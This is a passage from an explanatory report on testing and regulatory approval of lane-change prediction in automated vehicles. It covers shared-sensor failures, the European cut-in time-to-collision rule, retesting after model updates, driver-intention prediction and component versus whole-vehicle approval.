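Shared sensors cause a similar problem. If a truck hides a neighbouring vehicle from the only camera, both the predictor and the emergency brake will miss it. Both can also fail if a tracking program merges two vehicles into one and passes the error to both systems. As the second row of the table shows, a shared cause in only one miss out of 20 makes the required test about 50 times as long.

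The duration of a failure also matters. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) includes the duration of perception failures as a parameter. A failure that lasts a tenth of a second may delay a prediction without affecting the braking that follows, but one that lasts three seconds can cover the whole lane change.

Independence is also hard to measure on the road. To support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for the fallback, the manufacturer needs about 3,000 cut-ins that the predictor missed and the fallback handled. If the predictor misses 1% of dangerous cut-ins, collecting those cases would take 300,000 dangerous cut-ins and 30 million hours of driving. The manufacturer would need the same amount of driving if it gave the fallback no credit.

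Engineers therefore have to make the predictor miss lane changes deliberately. On a test track or in simulation, they can force it to output "stay" while another vehicle cuts in, and check whether the car still brakes in time. This shows that the fallback works without the predictor, but bad input that causes a real miss could also impair the fallback. To test for this, engineers can corrupt the shared inputs by removing the other vehicle from the camera image, shifting its position or delaying the data. They can also make the fallback less dependent on those inputs by giving it a different sensor, such as radar, and its own tracking software.

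An amendment proposed two weeks before the UN vote partly addresses both points. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would have manufacturers describe how the system responds to failures, including through redundant and diverse systems, and document the limits of each simulation tool. It gives no method for calculating how much credit a partly independent fallback deserves.

### Fixed assumptions in place of predictions

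A car can also follow a fixed rule about what its neighbours might do, and skip the prediction. The European rule takes this approach for cut-ins, with the same 0.72-second visibility condition as UN Regulation 157. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above a set value when the other vehicle is more than 30 cm into the lane:

minimum time to collision = closing speed / (2 × braking) + effective delay

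For ordinary cars, the assumed braking is 6 m/s² and the assumed delay is 0.25 seconds. This gives a value of 0.71 seconds at a closing speed of 20 km/h and 1.64 seconds at 60 km/h. For vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, the assumed braking is 2.4 m/s² and the delay is 0.16 seconds, which raises the value at 60 km/h to 3.63 seconds.

This rule is easy to test, and retraining a network doesn't change it. Anyone with recordings of real traffic can count how many cut-ins fall outside its assumptions. But it covers only what the car does after the neighbour has entered the lane. In the passing example, the rule doesn't require the car to avoid cut-ins that begin with less than 10.8 m to spare, which are the ones where the car relies on its predictor. A manufacturer could pass every cut-in test based on this formula and still have no evidence for the riskiest predictions, although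 it would also have to show the authority that the overall risk is reasonable.

A fixed rule can't cover every possible movement either. A car that always allowed for the vehicle alongside to change lanes could never pass anyone. Every workable rule assumes that some movements won't happen, so it is a simple prediction, the same for every driver. A rule that allows for too many movements can make the car brake unnecessarily, as when Regulation 157's second driver model braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

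A fixed rule and a learned model can work together. The rule might forbid passing any neighbouring vehicle that is moving towards the lane line faster than 0.15 m/s or will catch up with a slower vehicle within five seconds. The learned model could then make the car more cautious than the rule requires, but never less. The car would save less time by passing, but the manufacturer would have to prove much less about the model.

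The European rule lets manufacturers choose other parameters for cut-ins. If they do, they must document their assumptions, support them with data from vehicles in service and show that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk. A learned predictor could meet these requirements.

### Retesting after an update

A retrained model can improve on average and still fail in situations that the old one handled. Cruise's bus collision came ten weeks after a software release introduced the fault. If a manufacturer had to repeat its road test after every update, even the 1.5 million hours in the middle row of the error budget would be impractical, since they would keep about 2,000 cars driving around the clock for a month.

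Stored recordings reduce the work of checking an updated model. Engineers can run the old and new models on every dangerous cut-in the fleet has recorded and examine each case where the predictions differ. But if the team keeps adjusting the model until it passes the stored cases, they stop being a fair test. A separate group could help prevent this by holding back some of the recordings and regularly adding new ones. Stored cases also can't show how other drivers would respond if the update makes the car pass more often.

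Regulators have not settled when an update needs a new approval. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that regulators audit how a company manages its AI, including its data, testing and model changes. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the proposal as a way to avoid re-approving each model update. This would let companies correct a fault quickly, as Cruise did within two days of its crash, but it would also rely more on the company's own judgement that a change is minor.

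Monitoring cars on the road can reveal problems that testing missed. If 1,000 cars each drive 10 hours a day, a predictor that misses 1% of dangerous cut-ins will miss about one a day across the fleet, at the rates in the error budget. If an update tripled the miss rate, about 21 misses would appear in the first week instead of seven, and the manufacturer could withdraw the update before the fallback failed.

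The manufacturer would have to collect this evidence itself, because the European rule requires the car to record collisions, emergency manoeuvres, its own lane changes and the software version at the time, but not its predictions about other vehicles. General safety indicators are too coarse for the purpose. The European Commission tested several on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the SHRP2 driving study, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, and time to collision did so about 83% of the time (areas under the curve of 0.883 and 0.832). Such measures may show that a fleet is getting closer to other vehicles, but not that its predictor is the cause.

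### Predicting the car's own driver

A system that monitors its own driver needs a separate safety argument because a person is still driving. The driver remains responsible and must watch the road at all times under UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that assist with steering and speed.

The distinction between adding caution and reducing margins also applies here. If the car predicts that its driver is about to change lanes while a fast car is approaching from behind, it can warn the driver. If it misses the lane change, the driver still has the car's existing protection. But some systems might use the same prediction to silence a lane-departure warning, because the driver means to change lanes. A wrong prediction would then silence the warning for a driver who is drifting out of the lane while reading a message.

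Sunglasses, low sun or a hand on the face can hide the driver's eyes from the camera. The system should treat missing gaze data as unknown, because not knowing whether the driver checked the mirrors calls for a different response from knowing that they didn't. Filling the gap with a forecast of the driver's gaze can't show that the driver looked. Testers would need to compare results for the same people with and without sunglasses, and check that the system relies on the car's motion when it can't see their eyes.

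By the rule of three, a manufacturer would have to test the system on about 300 new drivers without a failure to show that it fails for fewer than 1% of people. If only 30 of them wore sunglasses, the manufacturer could show only that it fails for fewer than about 10% of people with sunglasses.

Distraction changes the meaning of the cues, and it was the main cause of false positives in Jain and colleagues' work. The test set therefore needs distracted drivers, including those who drift and those who plan a lane change without looking properly. Researchers can stage some of these cases safely in a simulator.

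Handover, when an automated system returns control to the driver, is an even harder case. The driver may have spent the last half hour watching a film, so glances at the mirrors in the first few seconds probably mean that they are taking in the traffic. A model trained on ordinary driving could misclassify these glances as signs of a planned lane change. Until tests show when intention predictions become reliable again, the simplest precaution is to ignore them for a set time after each handover.

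The UN rules already use gaze during handover to help judge whether a person is ready to take over. Among other things, the car checks whether the person is looking at the area relevant to driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want the test to accept gaze towards several relevant areas, which would presumably include the mirrors. They would also require the person to be in a position to operate the controls and to have responded appropriately to the handover. Gaze would be only one sign of readiness under their proposal, and it makes sense to be equally cautious when using it to predict a lane change.

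Drivers also adapt to the system. Someone who gets a reliable warning before every risky lane change may check the mirrors less, which leaves the predictor with fewer of the cues it depends on. As an invented example, suppose the model predicts 90% of lane changes that follow a mirror check and 40% of the others. If drivers check before 90% of lane changes, it predicts 85% of all changes. If they come to rely on the warnings and check before only 60%, it predicts 70%, and the extra misses are all among drivers who haven't checked their mirrors. An afternoon's test is too short to detect this, so the manufacturer would have to follow drivers for months and compare them with similar drivers whose cars give no warnings.

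When a warning works, the driver stays in the lane, so the log records a predicted lane change that never happened. More effective warnings therefore create more of these apparent false alarms. The comparison group also solves this problem, because the model runs silently in those cars and researchers can see what drivers do without warnings.

### Approving the predictor or the whole vehicle

A supplier might sell the same predictor to several manufacturers and would prefer to have it approved once, but the UN rules don't provide for this. In October 2026 the United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency presented the related idea of approving the whole automated driving system as a separate unit that manufacturers could install in different vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs reports that their paper lists independent audits and less repeated assessment among the benefits. The difficulties include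 dividing the requirements between companies, suppliers that withhold information, and uncertainty over who is legally responsible. Each would be greater for a predictor alone, because it is a smaller part of the system and depends on more of the rest.

Testing the predictor separately is still worthwhile because it can reveal weaknesses that crash records can miss, and it helps locate faults. If a car brakes late for a cut-in, the manufacturer needs to know whether the predictor, the planner or the sensors caused the delay. After an update to the predictor, engineers can run its tests overnight on stored recordings.

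A car's safety depends on its planner as well as its predictor's error rate, as the simulations by Bouzidi and colleagues showed. A miss rate of 1% might be acceptable in a car that always leaves room to brake, but far too high in one that relies on the prediction when it passes. The sensors matter too, since a model trained on data from a roof-mounted laser scanner may do worse with a camera behind the windscreen.

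Some vehicles have no separate predictor to approve, because a single AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. Japan has asked the UN group to consider these end-to-end systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan notes in its paper that it is hard to see how such systems reach a decision or to find the cause of an accident. Testers can still measure when these cars respond to a neighbouring vehicle that drifts, pulls out or turns back, but they cannot easily tell whether a late response came from a wrong prediction or a poor choice of speed.

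Evidence about the predictor can still go into the vehicle's safety case. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) cites a proposal to combine ISO 21448 with AMLAS, a method for building a safety argument for a machine-learning component. A supplier could document its predictor's miss rate, delay, false alarms and calibration, along with the sensors, roads and speeds for which the figures hold. The manufacturer would then have to show that its car stays within those conditions and that its planner can tolerate the remaining errors.

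European law has moved in this direction without approving components separately. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires manufacturers to make arrangements, such as contracts, for suppliers to meet many of the same safety-management requirements. For a bought-in predictor, such a contract would need to give the manufacturer access to the training and test records and notice of every change to the model. Otherwise, the manufacturer could not tell whether its own evidence still applied.
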